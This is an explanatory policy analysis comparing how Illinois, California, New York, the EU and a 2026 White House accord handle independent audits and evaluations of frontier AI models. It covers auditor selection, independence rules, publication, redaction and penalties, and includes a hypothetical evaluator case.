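Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audit rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an outside auditor every year.

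Under the act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make payment depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define a financial interest, restrict the auditor's other business with the developer or limit how many years the same auditor can serve. Gujarat's old system for auditing factories did require them to change auditors after three years, but the auditors still reported false readings.

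The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can make the auditor read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't mention access to the model itself. An auditor could argue that it needs to run the model to check a particular claim, but the act doesn't require it to do so.

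The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and public reports, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Because the developer writes the framework, it writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. For example, the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could probably write that it uses them when its staff think this would help. An auditor could then find full compliance even if no outsider had tested the developer's models.

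The audit could go further under the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. To check compliance, an auditor would have to examine whether the developer's evidence supports its public claims. A developer that ran ten tests and published only the most reassuring result might have trouble passing. It is hard to predict how thoroughly auditors will check this, because the act refers them to "generally accepted auditing standards" and frontier AI has few.

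The developer publishes the auditor's report and its own high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so the officials who enforce the law might see no more of the report than the public does.

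The act also protects safety staff who tell the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about serious dangers. It doesn't list auditors among the recipients, although other laws may protect someone who speaks to one.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. Only the attorney general can sue, and a developer can still release a model after a bad audit. Publicity may deter developers more than the penalty does, as long as journalists and customers can still understand the audit's findings after redactions.

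Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. It could have assigned auditors to companies and paid them from the same levy.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. It requires major developers to make their safety protocols public, according to *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds both laws very similar to the Illinois act, except for the Illinois act's audit. Latham & Watkins write in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that the audit has "no analog in California or New York law".

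Under both laws, a large developer must publish a safety framework and assess its own models. SB 53 also requires the developer to summarise those assessments when it releases a model and to report how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. Neither law requires an outside evaluator, so neither needs rules on who would choose one or what would make one independent. Developers can withhold trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The penalties are of the same order as those in Illinois.

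In September 2026, California passed two more laws that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI models' risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it the nation's first framework for third-party assessments. But the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says developers don't have to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit.

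SB 813 gives developers a reason to get an audit. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, an audit that met a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. This also gives developers a reason to prefer an auditor whose report is likely to help them in court. To limit this, the law requires the state to consider whether an auditing organisation is free of the assessed company's control, and it forbids payment that depends on results. The state can suspend or end an organisation's designation over a conflict of interest, a misrepresentation or a security lapse.

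SB 813 does little to inform the public about particular models. Designated organisations must send the state an annual report on their methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to publish what they found at any developer.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The bill text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. A research group's test of a model's hacking ability would therefore probably fall outside this definition, unless it was part of a legal compliance audit.

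AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of the state laws. An auditor can accept reasonable pay but can't have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't audit its own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the audited company with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. Accountants who follow their profession's own standards are exempt from these rules.

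An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company they audited for 12 months after the audit. Legislators weakened this rule before passing the bill, and the final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

The auditor must also describe any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. This is a good rule, but the report goes to the company that commissioned the audit, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The public might therefore never learn that a developer withheld records. An auditor that breaks the law can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general, after a chance to correct the problem or contest its removal.

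Both laws will matter more if California later requires audits. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards such requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The act's preamble says this can involve internal or independent external testing, so the act itself lets a developer do the whole evaluation.

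The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, asks for more. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, signatories have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model as well as testing it themselves. This is a test of the model rather than a compliance audit. The developer chooses the evaluators, and there are two exceptions:

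- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception depends heavily on the developer's own tests, as does the Frontier Model Forum's advice on lower-risk models. The second exception is reasonable while skilled evaluators are scarce, but a developer could make its search for them more likely to fail by offering poor terms. In either case, the developer has to justify going without outside evaluators to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question its reasons.

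The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, along with any available reports by outside evaluators. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The public may get only a summary of the developer's report, with sensitive commercial and security details removed. Signatories to the code also agree to give outside researchers free access to models after release and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing in good faith. None of the American laws gives outside evaluators such protection.

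Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules and evaluate models itself. This power goes well beyond disclosure, although Cooley (2026), a law firm, groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally require developers to assess and disclose risks. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. Those experts must be independent of every AI provider.

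Under the EU AI Act, a developer can be fined just for refusing the European Commission access to a model, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But the act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate models regularly or to publish what it finds, so the public could go years without seeing a Commission evaluation, even if the threat of one makes developers more careful.

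### Federal agreements in the United States

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which calls for an outside check on each company, but on very loose terms. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

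The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has the outside party assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A company could satisfy this with an audit of its procedures, tests that try to get past its monitoring, or both. OpenAI's pilots with embedded evaluators include some testing of models, so they arguably go further than the accord requires.

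Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can presumably choose its own auditor and agree on payment with it. The accord doesn't define independence, require anyone to publish the results or set a penalty for breaking the commitment. It does say that turning these steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

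An executive order that Trump signed in June also allows the federal government to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The public may learn little about how the government does this. In September, advocates were still asking the White House to publish the framework behind the reviews (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Congress has not passed the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, so it imposes no duties.

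### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Who evaluates | Who chooses and pays | Independence | Who publishes | What can stay secret | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developer; outsiders under the code, with exceptions; the Commission if it decides to | Developer chooses its evaluators; the Commission chooses its own experts | Commission's experts independent of all AI providers | Developer, sometimes only a summary; evaluators control their own findings | Commercial and security details | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
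| Illinois SB 315 | Developer tests; outsider audits compliance | Developer | No financial interest; pay not tied to results | Developer | Trade secrets, security, public safety | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Developer | — | — | Developer | Trade secrets, security | Civil penalties |
| California SB 813 | Designated organisation, if anyone hires it | Assessed company may pay | Free of the company's control; pay not tied to results | No duty to publish findings | Trade secrets, security | Organisation can lose its designation |
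| California AB 1405 | Registered auditor, for compliance audits | Audited company may pay | No impairing interests or self-review; 12-month gap for former staff | No duty to publish findings | Report can stay with the company | Removal from the registry; referral |
| White House accord | Developer; outside auditor or evaluator | Left to the company | No definition | No duty to publish | Left to the company | No penalty |

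### Would Fenwick count as independent?

Fenwick, the imaginary evaluator, wrote part of a developer's monitoring software. Its lead tester recently left the developer and still owns shares in the company. AB 1405 would stop Fenwick from auditing the monitoring, because Fenwick would be judging its own work. The law would also bar the lead tester if the tester's old job involved the subject of the audit, and the shares would probably be a problem too.

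The Illinois act might allow Fenwick to do the audit. The shares belong to an employee, not Fenwick, so the ban on financial interests may not apply. The act also has no rule against auditing one's own work. Fenwick would have to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in its report. But the developer could no longer choose which monitoring records Fenwick sees, because the auditor would have a right to everything reasonably necessary for the audit.

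The Commission would probably not appoint anyone from Fenwick as an expert, even to evaluate a different company's model. Under the White House accord, the developer could simply call Fenwick independent. If the developer disliked Fenwick's report, none of the American instruments would stop it from replacing Fenwick the following year.

### Does any of them require a joint evaluation?

All of these rules either leave the main safety report to the developer or don't address it. Illinois adds a compliance report that the developer publishes, and the EU's code adds outside tests, whose results the evaluators can publish themselves. If the Commission evaluates a model, its findings will be separate from the developer's report, and the developer won't have to agree with them.

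The rules bring competitors together to set standards. SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. Companies could agree on a common test and still each publish their own account of the results.

The laws don't forbid a joint report. Illinois lets a developer include the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, and several organisations could write that document together. Two developers could also hire the same auditor, which would make their results easier to compare. Both arrangements would be voluntary, and each developer would still be legally responsible for publishing what the law requires.
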